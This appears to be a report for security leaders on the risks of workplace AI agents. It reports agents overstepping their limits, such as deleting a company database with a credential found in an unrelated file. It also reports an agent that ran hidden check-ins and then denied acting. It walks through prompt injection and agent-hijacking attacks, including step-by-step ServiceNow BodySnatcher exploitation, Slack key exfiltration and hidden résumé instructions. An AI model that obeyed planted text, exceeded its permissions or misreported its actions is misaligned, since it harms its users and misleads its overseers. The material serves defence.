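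OpenAI also tested whether models overwrite changes that a user has made to the same data. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 out of 1 for avoiding this, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Both scored only 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly, so an agent can avoid damaging the user's data and still fail at the task. Because the tasks are deliberately difficult, the scores are a poor guide to how often agents overwrite users' changes in ordinary work.

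GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the target it had permission to work on in 48% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is a large improvement, but Astra was still flagged in the simulation despite its perfect score on the narrower test.

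Anthropic's tests show a similar trend. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's report on its Mythos Preview model, puts the rate of destructive behaviour at 18% to 25% for that model and 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. These rates are far higher than users would see because Anthropic supplied the opening of the model's response to test whether it would continue a bad course of action.

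These are the developers' own tests, and most involve programming. They measure whether an agent stays within its task, so an agent can pass them and still enter the wrong amounts in the right ledger.

### Old failures or a new kind of error?

The three incidents can be seen as ordinary failures of permissions and backups. In each, the software could do more than the task required, and the main restriction on it was a written instruction. A faulty script or a tired employee with the same token could also have deleted the PocketOS database. Crane blamed Railway's backup design as well as the agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Railway responded with a conventional safeguard, taking the 48-hour delay it already applied to some deletions and extending it to the route the agent had used.

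The opposing view is that agents make mistakes that older controls weren't designed for. The table sets out both views for each incident.

| Incident | Ordinary control that would have limited the harm | What the agent added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Permission to suggest deletions but not to make them | An instruction that worked for weeks apparently disappeared during a run |
| Meta forum | Approval before posting, and a second check on access changes | The agent published an answer after a request for analysis |
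| PocketOS | A narrower token, separate backups and delayed deletion | The agent looked for another credential when the first one failed |

Agents make old security weaknesses more likely to cause harm. An ordinary script that can't log in stops with an error message, but an agent may search for another way to finish the job and use a forgotten token that had been harmless for years. An employee might do the same, but would probably hesitate before using a credential from an unrelated file and would take longer to act.

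For deletions, the first view still leads to better practical advice. Every control in the second column predates AI agents and works whatever the reason for the mistake. For example, a company can block a model's access to its backups without first settling why the model deleted something.

The errors in DELEGATE-52 fit the first view less well. An agent that has to reorganise a price list needs permission to edit it, so narrower permissions won't stop the agent from changing the wrong price. A backup with the correct price helps only if somebody notices the error while the company still has that copy. By then, employees may have made dozens of legitimate changes to the list, which restoring the backup would erase.

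## Whose permissions an agent uses and how they are abused

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it found in an unrelated file. How much an agent can damage or leak depends on whose permissions it uses, and they may belong to someone who has nothing to do with the task.

Companies give agents access to workplace tools in four main ways. An agent can use the access of the person running it or of the employee who built it, have its own account, or share one set of connections with other agents.

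Suppose a finance manager builds an agent that answers questions about discounts, and a sales representative asks it about a customer. The customer's file contains a planted instruction to fetch the payroll spreadsheet. If the agent uses the representative's access, it can't open the spreadsheet, because the representative can't, but it can if it uses the manager's access. If the agent has its own account, it can open the spreadsheet only if the company has given that account access. If it shares connections with other agents, it can open the spreadsheet as soon as any of them needs it, because the shared connection must then include it.

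| Arrangement | What an attacker gains | What the audit log typically shows | When the employee leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current user's access | Whatever that user can open or change | The user's name, sometimes with the application's | Access should end once the company closes the account and revokes its tokens |
| Builder's access | Whatever the builder can reach, through anyone who uses the agent | The builder's name, even if somebody else asked | The agent stops working for everyone, or keeps a former employee's access |
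| Own account | Everything the account can open | The agent's name, but often not who asked | The agent carries on, possibly with nobody responsible for it |
| Shared connections | Everything that any of the agents has connected to | The name of the connections' owner, but often not which agent acted | Sign-ins can remain until somebody removes them |

One agent can combine several of these arrangements. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes agents that a team shares, whose links to Salesforce and other applications "can be connected by each person or configured for the whole team." A CISO therefore has to ask whose permissions each connection uses.

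An agent's chat history may omit actions the agent took, so it is a poor substitute for an audit log. Ido Hoorvitch, a security researcher at NewCore, found that SpaceXSI's Grok Bot periodically starts work by itself and can use the owner's connected applications with the owner's credentials. According to Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026), these check-ins left no record in the chat, and when asked, the agent denied having done anything. It requested permission before changing data, so the hidden activity seems to have been limited to reading. After NewCore reported the problem in November, an update let team administrators turn the check-ins off, but they remain on by default. The connected application's log would be better evidence, although it may name only the owner and not the agent.

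### The confused deputy

In AppOmni's first ServiceNow attack, the administrator's agent was a confused deputy, because it used its permission on behalf of someone who had none. The attack worked because ServiceNow checked whether the administrator could open the restricted ticket, but not whether the author of the instructions could.

Ordinary software can have the same weakness, and a common remedy is to check the permissions of whoever made the request. Borrowed access applies this check to the person typing but not to other people whose text the agent reads, because a call through a connector doesn't record which sentence prompted it.

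Willison's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* describes an early attack that abused a victim's permissions through Slack's AI search. The victim had access to a private channel that contained an API key, and the attacker posted text in a public channel. That text could make Slack's assistant show the victim a link with the key in its address. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker.

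The assistant showed the victim only what the victim could already open. Slack says its current assistant, Slackbot, also brings up only what the user has access to. This restriction is useful protection against curious colleagues, but it is much weaker against an attacker whose text the assistant reads, because the attacker only needs a victim with the right access.

### An agent with its builder's access

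If an agent runs with its builder's access, the system doesn't check the permissions of the person typing. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, describes how this happens with Copilot Studio in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*. When an employee builds an agent and connects it to tools, each connection uses the employee's own credentials by default. The employee then publishes the agent to Teams, where colleagues with less access can chat with it. Their questions, or text planted in a document the agent reads, can lead the agent to access the builder's data, which may include email, files, the staff directory and customer records, depending on the connections.

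The damage planted text can do may depend heavily on whose access the agent uses. Suppose 400 employees use an agent equally often and five of them can open the payroll file. If the agent uses the access of whoever starts the run, planted text can get it to open the file only when one of those five starts it, which is 1.25% of runs. If the agent instead uses the access of the person who built it, and that person is one of the five, this can happen in every run.

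Maxwell-Stewart says the controls that would limit the damage are all optional, so they are usually missing. These controls include rules about which connectors an agent can combine, approval before employees create new workspaces for agents, and detailed auditing. BeyondTrust sells products for controlling access, and Maxwell-Stewart does not say how many companies have left these controls off.

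When an agent's builder leaves the company, closing the builder's account may stop an agent that a whole department relies on. If the account stays open, the log will continue to attribute the agent's changes to a person who no longer works there. Heino Gevers of the security company Mimecast, quoted in *Sanctioned AI agents, not hackers, leaking credentials between departments* (Gibson, 2026), says the person who approved a tool is accountable for it, but accepts that this is harder to apply when whoever set it up has left.

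Product descriptions can leave it unclear whether an agent uses its user's access or its builder's. *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)* (Neely, 2026) describes a product called AgentKit, which makes each tool call as "the person who granted access" instead of through a shared account. This is borrowed access if that person is the user asking the question, but if it is the builder, everyone who uses the agent gets the builder's access.

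### An outsider with an administrator's identity

In January 2026 AppOmni published a more serious flaw in ServiceNow, which it named BodySnatcher. The attacker needed no account at the target company and no planted text. AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, by Aaron Costello, gives these steps:

1. ServiceNow lets outside services pass messages to its chatbot, so that employees can use it from Slack or Teams. It had added new connectors for AI agents, and each customer's copy came with the same secret for identifying the sending service.
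2. Anyone who had the secret could therefore send messages to the chatbot of any customer with these connectors active.
3. The connectors matched each message to an employee by email address alone, without a password or second login check. An attacker who supplied an administrator's address could act as that administrator.
4. A built-in workflow let such a message start any active agent that the administrator had permission to use, even one the company had never made available in chat. Costello used a record-management agent that ServiceNow supplied to every customer.
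5. The agent created a new user account and gave it the administrator role.
6. Costello reset the new account's password and logged in.

ServiceNow had set the agent's tool to require approval, so the agent asked before each change. Costello couldn't see the question, because the replies went to an address an attacker wouldn't control, but could guess when the agent was waiting and send a second message telling it to proceed. ServiceNow accepted that message as the administrator's approval. An approval step is of little use if the person who made the request can also approve it through the same channel.

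The flaw resembles a confused deputy, but checking the requester's permissions would not have helped, because ServiceNow had identified the wrong requester. The log would presumably have listed the administrator as the requester too. The effective remedy was a proper identity check. Costello says a second login check when the connector linked a message to an employee would have stopped the attack at that stage.

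Shared secrets and weak identity checks are old mistakes, and by Costello's account they would have posed relatively little risk here without the agent. At worst, an attacker could have sent IT support staff a message in somebody else's name and hoped they acted on it. With the agent, an attacker could use the same message to get an administrator account. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, accordingly classes the flaw (CVE-2025-12420) as execution with unnecessary privileges.

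AppOmni reported the problem on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the secret and removing the record-management agent. Companies that ran ServiceNow on their own machines had to install an update. ServiceNow said it knew of no attacks on customers (Willing, 2026, *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*). AppOmni's claim that BodySnatcher is the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far is hard to judge. AppOmni's advice to switch off agents unused for 90 days is sound, because this attack could start an agent that the company had forgotten about.

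### Drift and its stolen tokens

An attacker who steals an agent's tokens can use its permissions without misleading the agent. In August 2025, hackers broke into Salesloft, which makes sales software, and stole OAuth and refresh tokens belonging to its AI chat agent, Drift. Many companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce records, so the tokens gave the hackers access to those records.

The thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* by Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025). The hackers counted the records in a company's system and then exported data in bulk, including customer accounts, users and support cases. Afterwards they searched this data for passwords and access keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Google believes these credentials were the main goal.

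Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, it told The Hacker News (2025). The number that actually lost data may be smaller.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. But on 28 August, Google confirmed that the hackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised companies to treat every token stored in Drift, or connected to it, as potentially compromised. Revoking tokens did not disable the passwords in the stolen records, so the companies had to find and change those themselves.

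The hackers' queries would have appeared in Salesforce's logs as Drift's own activity. Larsen and colleagues therefore told companies to look for unusual behaviour by the "Drift connection user" and listed the network addresses and software labels that the hackers had used. The hackers deleted the record of their query jobs, but the logs survived. Drift's single identity gave investigators a place to start. The queries would have been much harder to find if they had been spread over hundreds of employees' names.

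An employee's departure would not have helped either, because when a connection has its own identity, its tokens keep working until they expire or someone revokes them.

A case from October 2026 also involved suppliers, although the published details don't mention stolen tokens. A startup called Cathedral said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to sensitive information at Anthropic, including salaries and Slack messages, by exploiting flaws in other companies' business software. *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. Cathedral told Anthropic what it had found, so this was a demonstration rather than a theft, and it affected one company. Anthropic said the researchers had earlier spent several days failing to break into its own software.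 The two cases suggest that a company's suppliers can be an easier target than the company itself.

### Bank balances in the company Slack

Sharing connections between agents can leak data without an attacker. In October 2026 Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, said that Grok Bot had posted his personal bank balances and a detailed list of expenses in a company Slack channel for executives. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the post appeared under Mac's own name. When Mac complained, the agent replied that it would check the channel and delete the post if it was still there, but colleagues might already have read it.

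Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, links the leak to several agents sharing one cloud computer. According to Cursor's product documentation, *Work with Grok Bot*, all of a user's agents work on the same computer, with the same files, browser sessions and command-line credentials, and can use any application the user connects. Each agent has its own screen, but Cursor warns that these screens are not security boundaries.

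A finance agent and a work agent can both see the bank account and post to Slack, although a user might reasonably assume that only the finance agent can see the account and only the work agent can post. If five agents each need two different connections, an attacker who misleads any one of them may be able to use all ten. Sharing connections is convenient because one agent can continue another's work, but it makes giving agents separate jobs nearly useless as a security measure.

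Cursor keeps users apart by giving each one a dedicated computer and requiring a shared agent to ask before it uses someone else's accounts. The weakness is that work and private life can easily mix within one person's set of agents.

The log is also least helpful in this arrangement. Mac's colleagues saw a message from Mac, and an administrator who checked Slack's records might have seen nothing more. To find out which agent posted it, someone would need the agents' own histories, which belong to the employee.

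Deleting an agent doesn't necessarily remove its access. Cursor says that files and sign-ins can stay on the shared computer after a user deletes an agent, and that the user must clean them up separately. This matters when an employee leaves, because work systems are so easy to connect. McAteer (2026), in *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, describes logging in to a work account on Freshdesk, a support-ticket system, and then having Grok Bot check for new tickets every fifteen minutes. If an employee with this set-up left, closing the Freshdesk account should cut the connection, but any copies of customer tickets the agent had saved could remain on a computer the company doesn't control.

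### Old permissions that become searchable

Many employees have access to far more than they use, such as old project folders, channels they joined once and files shared with the whole company. This is usually harmless while an employee has to know that a file exists and where to look for it. An agent removes that obstacle because it can search everything the employee has permission to open in response to a single question.

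For example, Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, which owns Slack, uses Slackbot to scan conversations for employees' concerns and operational problems. Slack's workspace owners and administrators could already access private messages, as Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations* points out. But reading thousands of messages to find unhappy employees would take a person weeks, so few executives would have tried before an agent could do it on request.

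The same change makes misplaced passwords more dangerous. Gevers describes a hurried employee who pastes text containing an API key into a shared workspace. Later, another department connects its AI assistant to the same Slack channel or Jira project, and the assistant indexes the key along with everything else. Nobody has broken an access rule, but the key is now in a second team's records. Mimecast sells monitoring for collaboration tools, and Gevers gives no count of such cases. The Drift thefts are better evidence of the danger, because the hackers searched for this kind of forgotten credential.

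An agent that borrows an employee's access is therefore only as safe as that employee's permissions. It can stay within them and still find a salary list that someone shared too widely in 2019. The log would show an employee opening a file they were allowed to open. Companies need to correct such permissions before they connect an agent, because afterwards they can no longer rely on the file going unnoticed.

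### Malicious and faulty connectors

A connector handles the data that passes between an agent and another system, and often the token as well. A malicious connector can copy or alter that data even if the agent works as intended. It can also give false descriptions of its tools, as the Model Context Protocol project warns. A connector that was harmless when the company approved it may become dangerous later if an attacker takes over its maker and issues a new version. The ServiceNow flaw shows that a connector that isn't malicious can do as much harm if it doesn't identify people reliably.

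If an agent never receives OAuth tokens, planted text can't get it to reveal them, though the text may still get it to misuse the connection. Cursor stores the tokens for Grok Bot's connected applications on its own servers, and the agent uses the applications without receiving the tokens. But the supplier then holds many customers' tokens in one place, which is what made Salesloft worth attacking.

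Blocking a connector doesn't always block the system behind it. If a company disables an application in Grok Bot, an agent with a browser may still be able to open that application's website and use an employee's existing sign-in. Cursor says that blocking this access requires its network controls, which are available only on its Enterprise plan.

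## Recruiting agents, profiles and automated accounts on professional networks

An agent with a browser can also use an employee's sign-in to LinkedIn, a professional network with more than a billion members. A company has much less control there than in Slack or Salesforce. Outsiders write nearly all the content, so almost anything the agent reads could come from an attacker. LinkedIn runs the system and keeps the logs. Anything the agent posts appears under the employee's name, and customers and competitors can read it.

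### From a profile to a candidate record

LinkedIn's own recruiting agent, Hiring Assistant, became available to all customers in September 2025 as an add-on to its Recruiter product, according to ERE Weekly. According to Brandon Hall Group's *LinkedIn’s Talent Solution*, the agent takes a recruiter's job description, suggests the qualifications to look for, searches for candidates, reads their profiles and résumés, explains why each one fits, and drafts a message to each. HR Brew (2025) reports that it can also handle some basic screening questions while the recruiter is away.

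With a recruiting agent of this kind, false or hostile text could reach the company's records as follows:

1. A candidate adds text to a résumé, perhaps in white letters on a white background.
2. The recruiting software extracts all the text, including the part that people can't see.
3. The agent compares the text with the job's requirements and writes an assessment.
4. The software saves the assessment in the candidate's record.
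5. A recruiter or another agent relies on the record to decide whom to contact, and the agent drafts the email.

By the fourth step, an invented qualification looks like the company's own finding. Usually, the result is that the wrong person gets an interview. The harm could be much worse if the agent can also read other candidates' files and send email without approval.

Applicants also use AI tools such as LinkedIn's Apply Assistant, which fills in applications and adds cover letters for paying members (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn automates job application process for premium users*). An employer's agent may therefore read claims that the applicant never checked.

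### The flan recipe and the Old English message

In 2025, text in a LinkedIn profile led a recruiting bot to add a flan recipe to its message. In May 2026, a software developer known as tmuxvim used a LinkedIn profile to instruct any AI that read it to use the title "My Lord" and write in the Old English of about the year 900, according to Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio*. The developer then posted a screenshot of a recruiter's message that began "My Lord Arthur" and continued in something like Old English.

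These stories prove very little. The Old English case rests on one person's screenshot of one message. Nobody has identified the software that wrote the message, so the case isn't evidence against Hiring Assistant. We also don't know how many other bots read the profile without following the instruction. Changing a message's style is much easier than getting an agent to leak data, since recruiting bots are supposed to tailor their messages to the profile.

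If the screenshot is genuine, it suggests that nobody read the message before it went out. According to Social Media Today, LinkedIn's Hiring Pro has hiring managers review each draft and allows up to five messages per job to candidates it has found. That review should catch a message in Old English, but probably not a plausible false claim about the candidate.

### Hidden text in 200,000 résumés

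*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. The team, which included researchers from Duke University, searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden text, and fewer than a tenth of those contained an instruction. In Duke's announcement, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Kingery (2026) wrongly says that at least 1% contained hidden instructions.

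The main detector had two stages. Ordinary software looked for text that a person couldn't see, such as letters smaller than 4 points or nearly the same colour as the page. A language model then classified each passage as an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident, such as a leftover from a template. A slower detector used a model to compare the extracted text with images of the pages and look for text that didn't appear in the images.

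The researchers compared the two detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand:

| Result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the main detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the slower detector flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The main detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03% of the full collection. Zhang and colleagues call this a lower bound because the detector misses some cases, but their hand checks imply that about 14% of its flags are false alarms. If that share holds throughout, the detector found about 1,750 real cases, or 0.9% of the collection. The hand checks found no real cases among 100 unflagged résumés, but a sample that small is consistent with a rate of up to about 3%. Because the number of missed cases is so uncertain, "about 1%"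 is a safer summary than "at least 1%".

Explicit instructions appeared in 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the newer of the study's two datasets and 4.3% in the older one. That is about 139 résumés, or one in 1,400. The rest contained hidden skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, when most screening software searched for keywords. Hidden keywords may also be more reliable than instructions, because they can work whether or not the employer uses a language model.

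Nobody knows whether any of these attempts worked. The data did not include hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test the hidden text on live systems because that could have harmed applicants. Kingery adds that people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions, and that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. In the announcement, Neil Gong, one of the researchers, also says such attacks "would have been completely effective" a few years ago, but the study offers no evidence for this.

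The announcement is also misleading about the trend. It reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025, but in the paper, the share of résumés with hidden text fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% over that period. The number of these résumés rose because hireEZ received many more résumés overall. If the sevenfold figure refers to that number, the total must have grown about tenfold. In the older dataset, the share peaked at about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Employers may therefore have more of these résumés to deal with, despite the falling share.

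The study covers only one platform, but *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) also presents real examples. Akdemir and Levy both work at the job site Indeed.

### Catching hidden text

General-purpose injection detectors did badly on manipulated résumés. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, 100 of 10,000 résumés were manipulated, and two of these detectors caught only 5% and 7% of those. A third caught 87%, but fewer than 1% of the résumés it flagged had been manipulated. A hidden list of skills, like a false fact in a document, has no wording that marks it as an attack. Comparing what a person sees with what the software extracts works better, and the study's main detector did this for about $0.0001 per résumé.

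In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested another defence, which keeps the résumé's text separate from the model's instructions. It stopped every attack on synthetic résumés, while 16.7% of attacks still worked with filtering alone. Real applicants may find wording that the test didn't include. Separation also wouldn't stop the more common trick of adding a list of skills, because the model is supposed to treat such a list as data.

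The law firm Mintz considers human review the most important safeguard. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* also notes that some applicant-tracking systems strip out formatting, which can make hidden text visible to reviewers. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary, or only the original page, can't tell that the agent read hidden text.

### An agent that speaks as an employee

An agent can also use an employee's LinkedIn account to write to other people. ContentIn's *LinkedIn Automation vs MCP* (2026) describes two ways to connect the agent to the account. The employee can grant access through OAuth, which covers actions such as posting and commenting, and can withdraw it in LinkedIn's settings. The employee can also copy a session cookie, the secret string that keeps a browser signed in, into the agent's software. The agent can then do nearly anything the employee can do on the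 site, and the employee has to log out everywhere to stop it.

ContentIn sells writing software for LinkedIn and is building its own connector, so it has an interest in criticising rivals. But it plausibly argues that most open-source LinkedIn connectors use the cookie because LinkedIn's public interface doesn't let ordinary developers search profiles or read other members' posts.

Companies also sell agents for this purpose. ConnectSafely.ai's *Get Inbound LinkedIn Leads on Autopilot* advertises an agent that comments on potential customers' posts "in your voice". The advertisement claims more than 1,000 active users but doesn't show how well the agent behaves.

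Suppose a sales engineer connects an agent to LinkedIn, work email and a calendar, and asks it to keep up with messages. This invented example shows what could go wrong:

1. A stranger with a convincing profile asks to connect, and the agent accepts. The stranger can now read posts that the engineer shares only with connections.
2. The stranger asks who is handling the company's move to a new cloud provider. The agent finds the project in the calendar and replies with two colleagues' names.
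3. The stranger asks about prices, and the agent offers a 20% discount that nobody approved.
4. The stranger writes to one of the colleagues, mentions the project and the engineer, and attaches a malicious file.

The agent's job is to answer messages, so the stranger doesn't need to hide an instruction. ContentIn warns that an instruction planted in a document could also lead an agent to publish something, but it gives no actual case. If the agent had only had access to LinkedIn, it couldn't have looked up the project in the calendar, but it could still have offered the discount.

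Colleagues at Meta could see that AI had written the forum post that led to the security alert, but a customer who receives a LinkedIn message from an agent using an engineer's account sees only the engineer's name and photograph. If the agent offers a discount, withdrawing it would be awkward for the company whether or not the offer is legally binding. LinkedIn's *User Agreement* (2024) makes members responsible for anything that happens through their accounts unless they close the account or report misuse, so under those terms the engineer is responsible for the agent's messages.

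### What LinkedIn forbids and what it enforces

LinkedIn offers its own agents but bans most automation by others. Its user agreement forbids using "bots or other unauthorized automated methods" to download contacts, send messages, comment or share posts. ContentIn quoted the same rule in July 2026. An employee who lets an outside agent use their session cookie to answer messages breaks this rule and could lose their account.

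The rules on posting through an OAuth grant are less clear. ContentIn points out that LinkedIn lets developers request permission to post for a member, while its developer terms forbid using its API to automate posting. ContentIn concludes that a person must decide on each post, which is a sensible reading but not LinkedIn's own.

LinkedIn sued two software companies, ProAPIs and Netswift, over mass copying of profiles. In September 2026, a federal judge in California finalised an agreement that requires them to stop scraping LinkedIn, stop using fake accounts and delete the data they took (Smalley, 2026, *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data*). According to LinkedIn's complaint, the companies created hundreds or thousands of fake accounts a day. LinkedIn usually blocked the accounts within hours, but each could copy hundreds of profiles first. At 1,000 accounts a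 day and 200 profiles each, that would be 200,000 profiles a day.

We can't tell from this order how LinkedIn treats an agent that sends a few messages a day from a real employee's account. Such an agent is probably harder to detect, since the account is genuine and the volume is low, but LinkedIn may have other ways to find it. *LinkedIn secretly tracks browser extensions on users’ devices* reports an allegation that the site runs a hidden script to check which extensions a visitor has installed.

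LinkedIn is more lenient with AI-written comments. In November 2026, it began ranking suspected ones lower instead of removing them (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*). Views of such comments fell by more than 20% in testing, so they may well keep most of their views. In August, LinkedIn had also dropped some of its own AI publishing features and let members flag suspected AI content for removal (Kitson, 2026, *LinkedIn regrets its own AI tools*). These measures are meant to reduce low-quality content, so a well-written comment that reveals a confidential project could easily pass them.

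### What a company can control

| Problem | What the company can do | What only LinkedIn can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in profiles and résumés | Check the files it receives for text that people can't see | Check profiles, and the text that Hiring Assistant reads |
| An agent that writes as an employee | Forbid tools that need a session cookie, and require approval of the exact text | Block the tool, restrict the account or remove the post |
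| A stranger whom the agent accepts as a contact | Have employees accept contacts themselves | Limit what connections can see or download |
| Finding out what an agent did | Keep records from paid seats and company pages | Search the full logs of personal accounts |

LinkedIn recently stopped letting members export their connections' email addresses and current employers, according to *LinkedIn implements restrictions on personal data access* (Hutchinson, 2026). This makes an agent that accepts every connection request a little less useful to an attacker, although an attacker who connects with it can still send it questions.

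A company has few rights over its employees' accounts. Under the 2024 agreement, an account belongs to the member, even if the employer pays for a Recruiter seat. The employer can control access to that paid service and get reports on its use, and the November 2025 version archived by ConductAtlas keeps these rights. They don't cover an agent that works through an employee's ordinary account.

Firms in regulated industries can also archive a member's activity and change or delete posts through an interface described in Microsoft's *Compliance APIs Overview*. They need the member's permission and must go through a developer that LinkedIn has approved. For messages in Sales Navigator, LinkedIn's paid sales tool, the archive starts when the firm enrols the member, and LinkedIn keeps the records for only 28 days, according to Microsoft. A firm that enrols an employee after an incident therefore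 can't recover the earlier messages this way, and one that doesn't copy the records within that time will lose them. A firm's own LinkedIn page is easier to archive, because a page administrator can connect it to Microsoft's archiving software with an ordinary login.

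## Finding the agents in use, approved and unapproved

A sales engineer who connects an agent to LinkedIn, work email and a calendar may never tell the IT department. The company can't restrict that agent or trace its changes until someone finds it. A CISO therefore needs an inventory of every agent that can access the company's data, approved or not.

### What counts as one agent

Published totals are hard to compare because suppliers count different things. Microsoft (2026) said in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May. That registry includes ready-made agents from Microsoft and other suppliers, so the total doesn't show how many do regular work, and many may do none. Data from the security company Token Security, in an article contributed to The Hacker News, suggests that nobody has ever used 65.4% of "agentic chatbots",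 although their credentials still work. The security company Reco counts "AI tools", which include browser extensions and MCP servers, according to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*.

A workable rule is to make one entry for each configuration that one person or team controls. Copilot is a single entry even if 10,000 employees use it, because an administrator sets it up and can switch it off for everyone. An agent that one manager built and 400 colleagues use is also one entry. But if 30 programmers have each installed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and chosen their own connectors, the company has 30 entries, because each copy can reach different things. Personal agents that share one computer and one set of connections, such as a Grok Bot user's, count as one entry.

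### Four groups of agents

The easiest agents to find are those the company built itself, such as a procurement agent that its developers run on a cloud platform, because somebody approved a budget for them. Even so, the company may have forgotten a pilot that is still running.

A second group is AI features inside software the company had already approved, such as Rovo in Jira. These are easy to overlook because nobody has to buy or install anything, and the feature may arrive in an ordinary update. Reco's chief executive, Ofer Klein, says in The Next Web's *Shadow AI is already inside your company* that a first scan often finds AI in meeting tools, customer-record workflows and other places the company doesn't consider part of its AI programme.

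Employees build the third group without writing code, in products such as Copilot Studio and Google's Workspace Studio. The company has approved these products, but an agent built in one is unsanctioned unless the company has also approved that agent for a stated use.

The fourth group, personal agents that employees connect to work accounts, could grow quickly. Fortune reported that OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, without waiting for a request. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

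Ten million is about 2.6% of the two countries' population. At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would have had about 130 Muse users within six weeks. Nobody has published how many users connect a work account, but if one in ten did, the company would have 13 agents that its IT department didn't set up. The real number could be much higher or lower, since office workers probably adopt such products faster than the general population and some employers block them.

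### Where to look

No single source covers all four groups.

| Source | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth grants | Outside agents that employees have connected to work email, files or chat | Agents that use a browser sign-in, API key or copied cookie, and AI built into approved software |
| Administrators' agent registries | Agents on the supplier's own platforms and on others the company has linked | Agents on platforms nobody has linked, most personal agents and some drafts |
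| Connector lists | The systems that a known agent can reach | Connectors that employees wrote or set up privately |
| Network and browser records | Use of AI services from company devices and networks | Personal phones, and agents that connect to work accounts from a supplier's cloud |
| Device scans | Agents on computers the company manages | Home computers, cloud agents and products the scanner doesn't recognise |
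| Expense records | Subscriptions that employees claim back | Free products, ones employees pay for themselves and features in existing contracts |
| Staff surveys | What an agent is for and who relies on it | Agents that people forget or would rather not mention |

OAuth grants are probably the best place to start, because they show which applications can already reach the company's data. GAT Labs explains that Google Workspace administrators can see which outside applications have access, which employees use them and which scopes they have. If an employee connects a personal agent to work email through OAuth, the grant appears there even if the agent runs entirely in its maker's cloud and sends nothing over the company's network. SC Media reports that Reco advises companies to look first at grants with at least 60 days of activity. That makes sense for finding agents that people depend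 on, but a malicious application can do its damage on the first day.

A grant usually names an application rather than an agent. If an employee has connected a general AI product to a work account, the list of grants may not show whether the product only summarises files on request or answers email unprompted, so somebody has to ask the employee.

Network records can show that a laptop contacted an AI service, but often not whether the employee used a work account or a personal one. Borah (2026) points out in *Shadow AI Agents* that personal accounts bypass the company's central sign-in system and audit logs. According to the security company LevelBlue, companies can't bring personal Claude or ChatGPT accounts into Agent 365, so these accounts show up only in network logs and in software that monitors the employee's computer.

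Device scans improved a lot during 2026. In May, Microsoft's page for unapproved agents could detect only OpenClaw, and only on company-managed Windows computers, according to Microsoft. By late October, Microsoft's security software, Defender, covered more than 50 supported agents and MCP servers on Windows and Macs (Microsoft, *Now generally available*, 2026). By mid-November, it covered more than 60 agents (Digital Matters, *Defender AI Agent Discovery*, 2026). A company that scanned in May and again in November would have found more agents even if nobody had installed any in between. Defender detects agents by observing their activity, so it may miss an agent that has been installed but hasn't yet run.

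Expense records and surveys are cruder but can reveal agents that leave no trace on company systems. People will probably answer a survey more frankly if they are asked which tasks they have automated than if they are asked whether they have broken the AI policy. Promising not to punish anyone who declares an agent by a certain date also helps.

### What the main suppliers offered by late 2026

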